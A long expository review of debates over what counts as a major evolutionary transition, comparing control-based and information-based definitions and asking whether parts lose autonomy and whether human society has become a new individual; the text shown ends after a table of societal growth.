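Queller joked in his review that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had written two books, one about inheritance and one about cooperation. Others have made this a serious objection. In *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*, McShea and Simpson (2011) concluded "Enough is enough" (quoted in Herron), arguing that the list of transitions lacks theoretical unity.

Language is the clearest example, because people who share a language still have children as individuals, and no larger unit reproduces in their place. Herron would therefore remove language from the list, along with the genetic code and, in most cases, sex. He compares this to astronomers' 2006 decision that Pluto was not a planet. He argues that a category is useful when its members are similar enough that what scientists learn about some applies to the rest. His criterion also adds cases that biologists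 have tended to overlook, such as the Portuguese man o' war, a floating colony of many specialised animals.

The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha reaches a similar conclusion in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, an article that shares its main title with the 1995 book. He would count as major transitions only those events in which formerly free-living units formed larger ones. He finds the idea of a change in how information is transmitted too vague. He also thinks the remaining events are more likely to form a natural kind, a group whose members are objectively alike, and that a general theory needs such a group.

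West and colleagues likewise study only transitions in individuality. Their definition requires that members be unable to replicate outside the group and that conflict between them be negligible. By this definition, neither social aphids nor *Melipona* bees have completed a transition. Social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can breed without helpers, while *Melipona* bees depend on one another but still compete over who becomes queen.

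Szathmáry replies that the two dimensions are intended, "a feature rather than a bug". He and Maynard Smith never claimed that every transition had all the common features, or that each feature mattered equally in every transition. He keeps both dimensions because natural selection requires units that multiply and pass on heritable variation. Evolution can change how the units multiply or how they inherit, and he sees no reason to expect every major change to be of the same kind.

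Okasha also reads Szathmáry as saying that a larger unit often cannot develop fully without a new inheritance system. A liver cell, for example, has the same DNA as a nerve cell, but it produces more liver cells when it divides. Without some way of passing on which genes are active, a body could not maintain different tissues.

Szathmáry also offers an explanation of the genetic code that would make it an egalitarian transition. He imagines two lineages of early cells whose codes only partly overlapped, so each could use some amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that the other could not. If the two codes came together in one cell, its proteins, including those that carry out the coding, would come to contain amino acids from both. From then on, neither code could replicate without the other. If this happened, one of the critics' main examples does involve independent replicators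 becoming parts of a larger whole. But the explanation is a reconstruction of very early events, and it does not apply to language.

The practical link is a good reason to study inheritance and individuality together, but it does not show that a change in inheritance without a new individual is the same kind of event as the origin of the eukaryotic cell. If no single feature is necessary, it is also hard to say what should not count as a major transition. Jablonka and Lamb want to include the nervous system, because it changed how cells exchange information and made social learning possible. Herron lists other proposals, including the immune system and the paired fins of fishes. Szathmáry puts the nervous and immune systems in another category, filial transitions, for new evolving systems that arise inside an existing organism.

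Szathmáry sets stricter criteria for recognising a major transition that is still under way. Units that used to reproduce independently must join, benefit from combining their functions, and show something new in their inheritance. If all three are present even in a rudimentary form, he writes, the population is "definitely on its way". Language clearly meets the requirement about inheritance. But Szathmáry says that human groups are too short-lived for a major transition in a purely biological sense, and he bases his case for including them on culture.

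Okasha is more cautious about treating cooperation as an early stage of a transition. Moderately cooperative groups may be stable as they are, and a full transition may require unusual conditions or luck. Multicellularity has evolved more than 20 times by Szathmáry's count, but the vast majority of prokaryotic lineages have never undergone any transition. Prokaryotes are still the most abundant organisms on Earth.

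## Should control or information define a transition?

Turchin defines a transition by a new level of control, while Maynard Smith and Szathmáry define it by a new way of passing on information, a new unit of reproduction, or both. The table shows the results of applying these tests to seven cases. Control has two columns because the result often depends on whether control includes any restriction (loose control) or only correction towards a goal using a sensor (strict control).

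| Case | Loose control | Strict control | New inheritance | New unit of reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multicellular body | Yes | Later, with hormones and nerves | Yes | Yes |
| Eukaryotic cell | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Genetic code | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Language | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Learning in animals | Yes | Yes, on Powers's account | No | No |
| Army | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
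| Compiler | Yes | No | No | No |

Every case passes the loose test for control, which suggests that the test is too easy. Only the multicellular body clearly passes all the other tests, and even there strict control came later than the body.

The eukaryotic cell passes both of the biologists' tests, because the host and the bacteria inside it came to reproduce together and the cell inherits more than one genome. It fits Turchin's original definition less well, because the partners were not copies of a single system. The host restricts what its former bacteria do, but nobody knows when it began to monitor and correct them.

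The genetic code and language are on the biologists' list because they changed how information is transmitted. Both exert control in a loose sense, since the code restricts which amino acids a cell adds to a protein and, for Turchin, culture steers how people think. But neither compares its results with a goal and corrects them. The code would also count as a new unit of reproduction if Szathmáry is right that it came from two codes that merged.

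Learning, the army and the compiler can pass only the tests for control. An animal that learns stores new information, but its offspring do not inherit that information, which is lost when the animal dies unless others copy the behaviour. An army grows by recruiting people born into families and does not produce offspring armies. A compiler, which translates a programming language, adds a level of control to a computer, but people still write and copy the programs, so there is no new unit of reproduction.

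Heylighen's distinction between structural and functional approaches, from his joint review in the journal *Complexity*, helps to explain these results. Structural approaches study how parts join larger wholes, and functional approaches study levels of information processing or control. Both theories mix the two. Turchin's account of multicellularity is mainly structural, and his sequence from movement to culture is functional. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's new units of reproduction are structural, and their new ways of passing on information are functional. Heylighen says their work bridges the two approaches without making the connection clear. The theories mostly agree about structure. They disagree about function because control and passing on information are different functions.

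Heylighen thinks each theory has what the other lacks. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry offer detailed biology and up-to-date evolutionary models, while Turchin offers a simple concept that unifies the cases. Turchin also covers the origin of thought, which the biologists do not mention.

### What counts as control?

William Powers's definition of control has four parts: a reference level (the goal), a sensor, a comparator that measures the difference between the reference level and the sensor's reading, and an effector that acts to reduce that difference. In *The origins of purpose*, Powers (1995) contrasts such a system with a ball in a bowl. If someone pushes the ball up the side, it rolls back, but the push supplied all the energy for its return. A control system has its own energy supply, so a small error can trigger a large correction, which Powers calls amplification.

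For example, suppose a heater warms a room by 99 degrees for every degree the room is below 20. If the room would be at 10 degrees without heating, it settles at 19.9. If it would be at 0, it settles at 19.8. Colder weather that would cool the unheated room by ten degrees therefore cools the heated room by only a tenth of a degree. The amplification factor here is 99, and as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Powers' Definition of Control* explains, the larger this factor is, the closer the system stays to its goal. Amplification also makes the relationship one-sided, because the heater largely determines the room's temperature whatever the weather.

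Joslyn (1995), in *Semantic Control Systems*, points out that under a loose definition that counts any stable state as control, a ball that rolls into a valley and stops there would be under control. The word would then apply everywhere and distinguish nothing. He asks which kind of control a metasystem transition needs and favours the strict kind, partly because it would exclude some chemical systems that form stable patterns by themselves. A year later, however, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control*, which he wrote with three others, allowed any part of the control loop to be missing in extreme cases. The four wanted a concept that applied as widely as possible, and they accepted that it covered cases most other authors would not call control.

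Powers would reserve the term metasystem transition for cases where one control system starts to act by setting the reference levels of others. On his account, learning comes close to this. He proposes that animals inherit reference levels for a few vital variables, such as stomach acidity. The nervous system makes random changes to its own organization, faster as the variables stray from these levels and slower as they recover.

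The bacterium *E. coli* navigates in a similar way. It cannot choose a direction, so it tumbles at random and then swims straight. If the concentration of an attractive chemical rises as it swims, it waits longer before tumbling again. It moves towards the source at more than half the speed it could reach if it could steer. The bacterium shows that random changes can serve a goal if a sensor controls their timing, but it does not show that brains learn this way.

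The army is harder to classify because its troops have goals of their own. A headquarters seems to have all four parts, since orders set a goal, scouts report the situation, staff officers compare it with the plan, and troops act. But in *Social Control* (1992), a discussion by Bourbon, Cziko and colleagues, Powers writes that no higher system regulates the interactions between organisms, and that there are "only limits". The educational psychologist Gary Cziko adds that "Nobody outside of me can reach in and change my reference levels." On this view, a soldier who obeys has adopted the order as a goal, and one who refuses will resist correction in a way that a heater cannot.

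The disagreement is therefore about whether getting people to adopt a goal is the same as setting it for them. If it is, a disciplined army passes the strict test; otherwise, an army would pass only if its soldiers could no longer refuse. Powers's definition depends on whether the parts can set their own goals, whereas under the loose definition volunteers, conscripts and prisoners are all controlled.

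Heylighen and Campbell take a middle position, defining social control as any constraint that makes individuals act more for the benefit of their social system than they otherwise would. This excludes the ball in the valley, because the valley does not make the ball benefit a larger system, but it includes laws, habits and moral rules, none of which needs its own sensor. The definition suits the study of cooperation, but it covers so many degrees of influence that we cannot use it to tell when a group has become a single controlled system.

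### Which changes in information count?

Strict control depends on stored information, as Joslyn shows with an imaginary organism that lives between warm and cold water. It can sense that it is too hot, too cold or just right, and it can go up into the warm water, go down into the cold, or do nothing. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible rules for matching actions to sensations. Only three of them keep the organism at the right temperature, because it must go down when hot and up when cold, although any action will do when it is just right. The laws of physics permit all 27 rules, so something has to select a workable one. In an organism natural selection does this, and Joslyn calculates the information involved as

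log₂(27/3) ≈ 3.17 bits

If Joslyn is right, a new level of strict control always brings new stored information. This kind of control also relies on inheritance, because natural selection could not have produced the organism's rule unless parents passed it to their offspring. But stored information does not require control, since a molecule can store information and pass it on without regulating anything.

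The information criterion also needs a threshold. If any new way of storing information is enough, learning should count as a major transition, because the nervous system stores what an animal has experienced. If the information must also pass to others, learning by itself no longer counts and language still does, but writing and printing seem to qualify too. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's original description, a change in how information is stored and transmitted, does not explain why language is a major transition and writing is not.

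One option is to count only changes that first make heredity unlimited. This rule would include language but exclude writing, because speech could already carry an unlimited variety of messages. It would also exclude the change from RNA to DNA, which was on the 1995 list. A chain of 100 RNA units can take more than 10⁶⁰ forms, so heredity was already unlimited before DNA.

Another answer is to define a transition by what it later made possible. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, replies that photosynthesis and vision also opened up many new possibilities, so this cannot be the whole definition. He adds that "information" means different things for DNA and for language, which evolved under different pressures. By contrast, similar benefits of cooperation explain both bodies and insect colonies.

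Like Herron and Okasha, Saberi therefore reserves the term "major transition" for the formation of new individuals. That is the better test, but changes in inheritance are still important, and Saberi accepts that biologists can legitimately study the history of life from other points of view.

### Managers and free riders

A new unit of reproduction will not last if free riders can break it up. In *Evolution's Arrow* (2000), John Stewart offers a solution that connects Turchin's theory with the biologists'. As Heylighen describes it, a "manager" takes control of a group for its own benefit, as a shepherd does with a flock. Free riders reduce what the group produces and therefore what the manager can take, so the manager gains by suppressing them.

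The two invented colonies of 100 cells, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20, grow to 244 and 136 cells. A manager that takes a tenth of each colony gets about 24 cells from the first and 14 from the second, so it does better when there are more cooperators. Without penalties, a free rider leaves 0.2 more descendants than a cooperator in the same colony. If the manager's penalties reduce each free rider's descendants by 0.3, a cooperator leaves 0.1 more than a free rider, and the cooperators' share rises inside each colony even without selection between colonies.

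Stewart's examples of managers include DNA, which took control of the cycle of chemical reactions that led to the first cells, and chieftains who seized power over small bands by force and gradually became organizers of cooperation. The manager can also be inside the members, as with genes that make insects help their nest-mates, or moral and religious restraints in people. Heylighen and Campbell propose a related solution that requires no single manager. If people tend to copy the majority, the group can acquire shared controls that keep cooperation from eroding.

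A manager is selfish, so its interests must stay tied to the group's. If it could strip one group of resources and move to the next, it might gain more by exploitation, just as bacteria that spread directly between hosts may gain by harming their current host. DNA inside a cell has little opportunity to do this, less than a chieftain who can take the band's wealth and leave.

Some transitions also seem to have begun without a manager, since the clones and monogamous families that West and colleagues describe had little competition to suppress. Control is more useful when the partners are unrelated, as with mitochondria from two parents. Of Bourke's three phases, a manager would matter mainly in maintenance, after the group has formed. Control can therefore stabilise a transition in individuality without defining it. There can also be a great deal of control without a new reproducing individual,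 as in an army.

### Transitions in nervous systems

Turchin's sequence from reflexes to thinking has no counterpart on the 1995 list, but other researchers have since proposed similar sequences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes four kinds of creature: those that adapt only by natural selection, those that also learn by conditioning, those that can try out actions in an internal model, and those that have language and learn from their culture. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose five stages, from simple learning with neurons to the use of symbols.

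Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, object to defining transitions by new abilities. If an ability was useful when it appeared, ordinary natural selection explains it and there is no need for a special kind of event. If it was useful only to later descendants, its origin remains a mystery, because evolution does not look ahead. They instead look for changes in the structure of nervous systems that could have spread for ordinary reasons, such as efficiency, and that also changed what could evolve afterwards. They concentrate on control flow, which is how information moves through a nervous system and how its parts coordinate. They identify five types:

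- Decentralized: a diffuse nerve net without a brain, as in hydra, small relatives of jellyfish.
- Centralized: a brain that collects information from the senses and sends commands to the body, as in flatworms.
- Recurrent: a brain in which the output of later stages feeds back to earlier ones, as in insects.
- Laminated: several recurrent systems that work in parallel and interact, as in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as octopuses.
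- Reflective: a brain that can modify its own control flow, as in humans.

The last type resembles Turchin's step from associating to human thinking, in which people gain control over a process that previously ran by itself. The match is worse for learning, which Turchin treats as a single step. Barron and colleagues report that hydra can learn to ignore a repeated stimulus and that sea anemones, which have no brain, can form simple associations. Worms with a central brain can generalise and take context into account, and insects can connect stimuli that occur at different times. Learning seems to have developed gradually across several kinds of nervous system, so a single step is too simple.

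Barron and colleagues also use "control" differently from Turchin. He asks which activity governs another, while they ask how information travels. A brain can become recurrent without gaining a new highest controller. Their work supports his idea that a few changes in organization transformed what animals could do, but it does not confirm his particular levels.

Saberi thinks that this proposal and the one by Ginsburg and Jablonka both succeed and that they complement each other. But he argues that transitions in cognition and transitions in individuality are separate kinds of event, with no overlap. When a brain becomes recurrent, the animal does not merge with other animals, and no new unit of selection appears. If he is right, Turchin's sequence can be a worthwhile history of nervous systems, but Turchin was wrong to treat its steps as the same kind of event as the origin of multicellular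 bodies.

### Is there a direction?

Turchin sees each metasystem transition as a step towards more complex organization, and Stewart also considers evolution fundamentally progressive, but Maynard Smith and Szathmáry see no theoretical reason to expect complexity to rise. They disagree about whether evolution tends to produce more levels of nesting or whether these levels could have accumulated without such a tendency. Nobody disputes that the most complex organisms now have more levels than the first living things did.

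Okasha points out that the first organisms had the lowest possible level of nesting, so random change alone would have raised the average. Suppose that 1,000 lineages start at level 0. In each period, a tenth of the lineages at every level move up by one and a tenth move down by one, except that those at level 0 cannot go lower. After one period, 100 lineages are at level 1. After two, 820 are at level 0, 170 are at level 1 and 10 are at level 2. The average and the maximum have both risen, although steps up are no more likely than steps down. The real pattern is similar in that most prokaryotic lineages have never gone through a transition.

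On the other hand, multicellularity has evolved many times, and larger units often have complicated, useful organization that random change alone is unlikely to have produced. Okasha takes this as a sign that natural selection played an important part. But selection can favour a larger unit in particular conditions without favouring larger units in general.

Powers offers a reason to expect control to increase over time. In his speculative account of early life, molecules that counteract disturbances copy themselves more accurately and so become more common. When a disturbance is too strong for them, copying errors multiply, and occasionally a variant arises that can resist it. Powers expects that more often control collapses and the population dies out. His account therefore predicts long periods of stability interrupted by crises, with a trend towards greater control only among the survivors.

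Other authors have looked for a trend in the dates of the transitions. Pettersson calculated that new levels have appeared at an accelerating rate since the origin of life. Heylighen objects that Pettersson left out the earlier steps to particles, atoms and molecules, where the rate seems to have slowed. Richard Coren measured growth in information processing and also found an acceleration. But he counted 13 transitions instead of Pettersson's nine levels, so Heylighen thinks their models cannot really be compared.

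Okasha doubts that data on past trends could settle the question, because someone who believes in an upward or downward tendency can attribute any contrary trend to outside constraints. He thinks a well-supported theory of transitions would help more, because it could identify the selective pressures and ecological conditions that make a transition likely.

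## Do the parts lose autonomy in a transition?

Autonomy can be reproductive (the ability to reproduce alone), behavioural (the ability to act in many ways) or decisional (the ability to set one's own goals). An individual can lose some autonomy of one kind and keep another. For example, a sterile worker ant leaves no offspring but still walks about and forages. A conscript has to follow orders but can still have children.

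Behavioural and decisional autonomy are easy to confuse. Suppose a landlord replaces the thermostat in a flat with one that takes its setting from a central computer. The heater has the same range of behaviour as before, but its goal now comes from outside the flat.

Writers on transitions often use one word for all three. Times Higher Education's *Selfish rebels in a parliament of genes*, a review of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's 1995 book, describes each transition as a case where some entity "voluntarily surrenders part of its own freedom" to a larger group. Genes and cells cannot volunteer. The reviewer explains that this freedom is the ability to replicate alone.

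West and colleagues include the parts' loss of reproductive autonomy in their definition of a transition in individuality, so the loss is not an empirical finding. The information criterion, which put the genetic code and language on the 1995 list, doesn't require any loss of autonomy. People who learn to speak, for example, can do more than they could without language.

Szathmáry adds that a transition succeeds only if the higher level somehow constrains evolution at the lower level. This constraint limits which variants of a cell or gene can spread over generations, but it doesn't determine how much a cell can do from one minute to the next.

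Turchin's theory has the opposite emphasis. A controller restricts what the parts do, so by definition they lose some behavioural autonomy. In the 1993 version, the controller also governs how new copies are made, but this is weaker than taking reproduction away from the parts. For example, an army controls how many soldiers it recruits, but the soldiers can still have children. Whether the parts lose decisional autonomy depends on what counts as control. Under Powers's narrower definition, one control system sets the goals of others, so the parts necessarily lose some.

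| Kind of transition | Reproductive autonomy | Behavioural autonomy | Decisional autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition in individuality | Lost by definition | Often reduced | Left open |
| Genetic code, language | No loss required | No loss required | No loss required |
| Metasystem transition (Turchin) | Left open | Reduced by definition | Left open |
| Metasystem transition (Powers) | Left open | Left open | Reduced by definition |

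### Freedom and constraint

Joslyn (1992) argues in *Freedom and Constraint in a Metasystem Transition* that the parts of a metasystem determine what the whole can do, while the whole confines the parts to certain pathways of activity. The whole also has properties of its own that can vary. The freedom of the metasystem therefore divides into the freedom of the parts, which the controller reduces, and the freedom of the whole, which may rise.

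Joslyn describes two extreme ways of dividing freedom between a whole and its parts. In a sealed, insulated box of gas at equilibrium, the pressure and temperature stay constant while the molecules move as randomly as possible, so all the freedom is in the parts. In a machine, the structure forces every part along a fixed path, so the parts have no freedom. Bodies, colonies and armies fall in between, but Joslyn doesn't give a method for working out where.

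Any freedom the parts lose does not necessarily go to the whole, though he writes of trading the stability of the whole for the instability of the parts, which may suggest that it does. The parts of a clock have no freedom, and the clock has none either, since it can only go round. The parts of a typewriter are just as constrained, but the machine can produce any text. The typist determines which text it produces, so even when a whole has many possible states, something outside it may select among them.

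A small calculation makes the loss easier to see. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in *Constraint*, measure a system's variety V by the number of independent yes-or-no variables needed to describe its state, and define constraint as

C = V_max − V

where V_max is the variety the system would have if all its variables were independent. Two separate switches have four joint states: both on, both off, and one on with the other off in either order. Their variety is 2 bits. If a link forces them to match, only "both on" and "both off" remain, so the variety is 1 bit and the constraint is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

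Each switch can still be on or off. The pair has lost only the combinations in which the switches differ, so neither can now change without the other. The constraint is 1 bit whether the first switch drives the second, the second drives the first, or a third device drives both. It therefore measures how much the parts' behaviour depends on one another, but not what sets their goals.

Now suppose that each switch runs a motor under one end of a heavy platform, and that one motor alone would tip the platform over. If the switches flip at random and independently, they are both on only a quarter of the time, and the platform tips half the time. Once they always match, they can raise or lower the platform without tipping it. The separate switches could also both be on, but only by coincidence. The link has halved the number of joint states, from four to two, and made a useful action reliable.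 Similarly, heart cells pump blood only if they contract in a coordinated order.

The whole can also have more freedom than any of its parts had. Ten switches linked in five matching pairs have 2⁵ = 32 joint states, compared with 1,024 for ten independent switches and two for a single switch. Whether the transition increased freedom therefore depends on whether the whole is compared with one part or with the same number of independent parts. An animal can do many things that a single cell cannot, even though its cells have fewer joint states than the same number of cells living separately.

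Joslyn said only that the freedom of the whole "may" increase. A 1997 Principia Cybernetica page he wrote with Heylighen and Turchin says, without that qualification, that a metasystem transition increases the system's overall freedom and adaptivity. The switches show why the qualification matters. If the motors had stood under two separate platforms, linking them would have removed two joint states and gained nothing.

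Heylighen defines a system in terms of constraint. Heylighen and Joslyn (1992), in *System2*, start with every combination of states that the elements could have. A system is the subset of combinations that can actually occur, and the constraint is the difference between the two sets. Two independent switches are therefore not a system in this sense, but they become one when something rules out at least one of their joint states. Heylighen treats control as the special case in which a separate system imposes the constraint.

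If every system is a constraint, parts always lose some freedom by joining one. This is true by definition, so we can't infer from it how much freedom they lose or whether they ever used it. Heylighen and Joslyn give the example of a planet that the sun's gravity keeps in orbit. The planet has less freedom than an imaginary one that could go anywhere, but it hasn't lost an ability it once had. To show a loss of autonomy, one has to compare the parts of a whole with similar units that live alone.

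### Fewer parts inside each cell

Daniel McShea, one of the two critics who called the 1995 list miscellaneous, made such a comparison for cells in *A Complexity Drain on Cells in the Evolution of Multicellularity* (2002). He tested the prediction that lower-level organisms lose internal parts as the larger whole takes over feeding, defence and reproduction.

It was hard to decide what counts as a part. *Three Trends in the History of Life* (McShea, 2015) defines a part as a set of elements that interact strongly with one another and weakly with everything else. Nobody can measure all those interactions, so McShea identified parts by visible signs. The clearest parts float free inside the cell, like the nucleus. Others touch their surroundings but differ from them in composition, like the junctions between cells. Others differ only in shape, like an amoeba's temporary "foot".

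He counted the kinds of parts in published electron microscope pictures and descriptions. Because biologists often don't report common structures, he assumed that every cell had a standard set, including mitochondria, unless the description said otherwise. The averages below exclude this set. Protists are mostly single-celled eukaryotes. Choanoflagellates are close relatives of animals, and chlorophytes are green algae related to land plants.

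| Kinds of parts counted | Animal cells (30) | Land plant cells (18) | Protists (26) | Choanoflagellates (5) | Chlorophytes (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-floating | 0.36 | 0.67 | 1.69 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Also those that differ in composition | 1.50 | 2.22 | 3.73 | 2.80 | 3.51 |
| Also those that differ in shape | 2.39 | 2.22 | 4.55 | 3.98 | 3.51 |
| Also doubtful cases | 2.77 | 2.44 | 5.54 | 4.60 | 3.90 |

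When free-floating parts, composition and shape were all included, animal and plant cells had about half as many kinds of parts beyond the standard set as protists did. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The result also holds when animal and plant cells are compared with their closest relatives, except that choanoflagellates had no free-floating parts beyond the standard set, while animal cells averaged 0.36.

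"About half" exaggerates the difference between whole cells, because the counts leave out the standard set of parts. If that set contained ten kinds, for example, the totals would be 12.39 for animal cells and 14.55 for protists, a difference of about 15 per cent. The comparison also uses living species, so it assumes that modern protists are a fair guide to the ancestors of animals and plants. The comparisons with choanoflagellates and chlorophytes help with this, but the choanoflagellate comparison involves only five cases.

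Some evidence comes from other levels. Bryozoans are small sea animals that live in colonies. McShea reports that the more the members of a colony differ from one another, the fewer kinds of anatomical parts each member has on average. He suggests that natural selection removes parts a specialist no longer uses because maintaining them takes resources. This explanation is plausible, but he says there is no positive evidence for it yet.

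McShea infers from these counts that autonomy moves from the parts to the whole in a transition. A body can keep its internal conditions steady and act in more ways than a single cell, while its cells become simpler, less flexible and more like the parts of a machine. He calls this change in the cells "machinification" and suggests that it also protects the whole, since parts that can pursue their own advantage may destroy it. Machinification cannot be complete, because a body needs cells that can divide, and this leaves it open to cancer. In Joslyn's terms, cells have moved from the gas towards the machine without reaching that extreme.

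The inference from fewer kinds of parts to less autonomy is weaker than the counts themselves. McShea calls the argument "vague, hand-waving, and improbable-sounding", and says that biologists would need a way to measure autonomy before they could test it. A cell with few kinds of parts may still behave in varied ways. Human red blood cells have lost all their internal structures and drift with the blood, but white blood cells crawl through tissue and engulf bacteria.

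There is even less evidence about decisional autonomy. In *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, Newman, Benítez and colleagues ask what happens to the agency of cells, which includes the ability to respond to the same situation in more than one way. Their clearest case is programmed cell death, in which a cell dies as a normal part of the body's development. They regard this as a transfer of agency from the cell to the group.

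The cell no longer acts for its own survival, but it may be carrying out an inherited response to a signal, in which case no higher system has set it a new goal. Newman and colleagues accept only provisionally that cells have real agency. They acknowledge that others think cells merely appear to have it because biologists don't know all the causes of their behaviour.

### Why some parts cannot leave

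An army restricts a conscript's behaviour but leaves him able to find food, earn a living and raise children, so he can go home when the war ends. A liver cell, however, relies on other cells for food, oxygen and protection, and soon dies outside the body unless someone keeps it alive in a laboratory. Biologists sometimes call this kind of dependence contingent irreversibility. It is "contingent" because the parts' history, rather than a law of nature, makes a return to living alone very unlikely.

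*A degenerative process underlying hierarchic transitions in evolution* (Deacon, 2022) proposes how such dependence could arise without anything forcing the parts together. Suppose two microbes live side by side, and each can make vitamins A and B, which leak into the water. A mutation that stops the first microbe from making A would normally kill it, but here it can use its neighbour's supply. A mutation that stops the second from making B is harmless for the same reason. Once both mutations have spread, neither microbe can live alone, and natural selection starts to favour whatever keeps them together.

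In Deacon's account, the early losses are neutral because a duplicate of the function makes up for the damage. McShea describes the Black Queen hypothesis, which concerns similar losses in communities of ocean bacteria. According to this hypothesis, selection favours the losses, because making a substance uses resources that a bacterium can save by living on what leaks from others. In both accounts, each organism can lose autonomy and still do as well as before, or better, as long as its partners are there.

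Neither process needs a controller, so organisms can lose the ability to live and reproduce alone without a metasystem transition in Turchin's sense. Conversely, an army can control its soldiers without making them unable to leave.

A part that has lost many functions will almost certainly not recover its independence, though one that has lost a single function might. If a lineage had a one in a thousand chance of regaining each lost function before dying out, its chance of independently regaining three would be one in a billion. These figures are invented, and the real chances would vary from one function to another.

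According to *Evolution of Multicellular Complexity in The Dictyostelid Social Amoebas*, some lineages have abandoned multicellularity altogether. McShea reports that he and a colleague found gains and losses of hierarchical levels to be equally common. These findings conflict with the claim that transitions in general are irreversible, but they are compatible with the narrower claim that reversal becomes unlikely once the parts have lost several functions they would need to live alone.

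Cancer looks like a very limited return to independence. A tumour cell has regained the ability to divide when the rest of the body would stop it, but it still depends on the body's blood supply and normally dies when the body does.

### Groups that keep the way out open

Cellular slime moulds show that cells can give up their autonomy temporarily. Their amoebae can live and divide as single cells for many generations, and gather into a multicellular body only in harsh conditions, when it helps them to disperse. Together they move and develop as a group, so they lose some behavioural autonomy, but as a population they keep the ability to reproduce alone. Because the amoebae can live alone and some of them cheat, West and colleagues find that they are not mutually dependent and that conflict between them remains.

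Partners can also depend on each other to different degrees. Peas, beans and other legumes house bacteria that supply them with nitrogen, but the plants can grow and reproduce without the bacteria. Okasha gives lichens as an example of an obligate symbiosis, in which the partners need each other. Even there the dependence may be one-sided, since the fungi seldom live on their own but some of the algae do.

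The biologist Jacobus Boomsma wants a sharper boundary. As Bourke describes his view, a transition happens when helpers become irreversibly committed to helping, as the cells of a body are. Even so, committed workers in some ant, bee and wasp species, though no longer able to found a family, can still lay eggs that develop into males.

A group can also improve by controlling its members less. Ronfeldt, in *Decontrol vs Control Problems*, argues that societies become more complex partly through "decontrol", for example when a government stops dominating the economy and lets markets develop. He complains that cyberneticists have studied control but neglected its removal. His examples are all from societies, not biology, but they are a problem for anyone who expects each new level of organization to leave its members with less freedom than the last. A market still constrains people through prices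 and contracts, but they may have more choices than they had under the government's orders.

So how much autonomy the parts lose is a separate question from whether a transition has occurred. They are certain to lose reproductive autonomy only where the definition of a transition requires it. They are certain to lose behavioural autonomy in the thin sense that any system rules out some combinations of states, and McShea's counts suggest that the cells of animals and plants lost more than that. The claim that parts lose decisional autonomy is mostly an interpretation. People who joined a larger system could lose much of their freedom to act and still be able to leave, as conscripts can, or they could keep their daily freedom while gradually losing the skills they would need to live without the system.

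## Has human society already gone through a transition?

Many claims about AI assume that people are already partly integrated into something larger. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, for example, Rainey (2023) asks whether people are about to undergo a "further" major transition, beyond the one that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought had produced human society. AI might extend a process that is thousands of years old if societies already resemble organisms, but it would have to start the process itself if they don't.

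People have compared societies to organisms since at least Plato, but attempts to test the comparison are recent. In 2023 *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* devoted an issue to the question. Its introduction, *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023), which Szathmáry co-wrote, again distinguishes new individuals from new inheritance systems. The evidence for a new inheritance system in humans is much better than the evidence for a new kind of individual.

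### Culture as a controller and an inheritance system

Turchin regarded society as a metasystem that controls its members through culture, and Szathmáry kept societies with language on his list of major transitions. Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argued in 2021 that culture is overtaking genes as the main human inheritance system. If people move to a colder region, for example, they can copy the design of a warm coat within a few years, while natural selection for thicker body hair would take many generations. Once everyone has a coat, thicker hair brings little advantage and is less likely to evolve.

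Nejad Kourki (2025) explains in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* that Waring and Wood expect a transition in individuality to follow, in which societies become superorganisms. That step needs its own evidence, because a cultural trait such as the design of a coat can spread to neighbouring peoples and then no longer ties its users to one society. *Not by Selection Alone* (2025) describes genes and culture as separate but deeply intertwined systems, so "overtaking" may also be too simple a description of the change in inheritance.

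Davison and Michod (2023), in *Steps to individuality in biology and culture*, look for a much earlier transition, among the makers of the first stone tools. They start with the steps by which single cells became bodies. Cells form groups, cooperate, limit conflict and divide the work, until each cell does badly alone while the group does well and passes on its traits. In the green alga *Volvox*, for instance, small cells swim and never reproduce, while larger cells reproduce.

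Davison and Michod then look for the same steps in how early humans obtained and butchered large animals, from about 2.6 million years ago. This required several traditions: finding suitable stone, making tools, getting a carcass and cutting it up. Most were of little use without the others. Some chimpanzees also combine two traditions, opening a termite mound with a strong tool and then extracting the termites with a delicate one, but each can exist alone. Davison and Michod conclude that the evidence supports a transition in which early humans and their linked traditions merged into a new "bio-cultural individual". They find no clear equivalent of the *Volvox* cells that never reproduce.

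Nejad Kourki makes the good objection that traditions are more like traits than organisms. A bird's flight depends on both its wings and its light bones, but the wings and bones are not two individuals that merged.

### Twelve thousand years of growth

Carmel's *Human societal development* (2023) tests whether societies have changed the way bodies and insect colonies did when they formed. In an earlier study, Carmel and Ayelet Shavit had found that these units grew by several orders of magnitude, their parts became more specialised, and, early in the process, the parts lost the ability to live separately. Carmel looks for the same three changes in human history. He measures size by the population of the largest polity (a tribe, city-state, nation or empire) at each time, and specialisation by the number of occupations. The third change, inseparability, means that individuals or small groups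 can't survive and reproduce in complete isolation from other societies.

| Time | Society | Population | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15,000 years ago | Bands of hunter-gatherers, grouped into tribes | 25–40 per band | 2–4 |
| About 8,600 years ago | Çatalhöyük, a town in Anatolia | At least 3,500 | No sign of an increase |
| 5,800–5,100 years ago | Uruk, a city-state in Mesopotamia | About 90,000 at its peak, with its hinterland | More than 10 |
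| 5,100–3,900 years ago | Egypt | 0.9 million, later 1.6 million | More than 60 by the end |
| 2,500 years ago | Persian Empire | 17–35 million | Not given |
| About 2,000 years ago | Roman Empire | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| Recent | China for population, United States for occupations | Over 1 billion | 5,412 |

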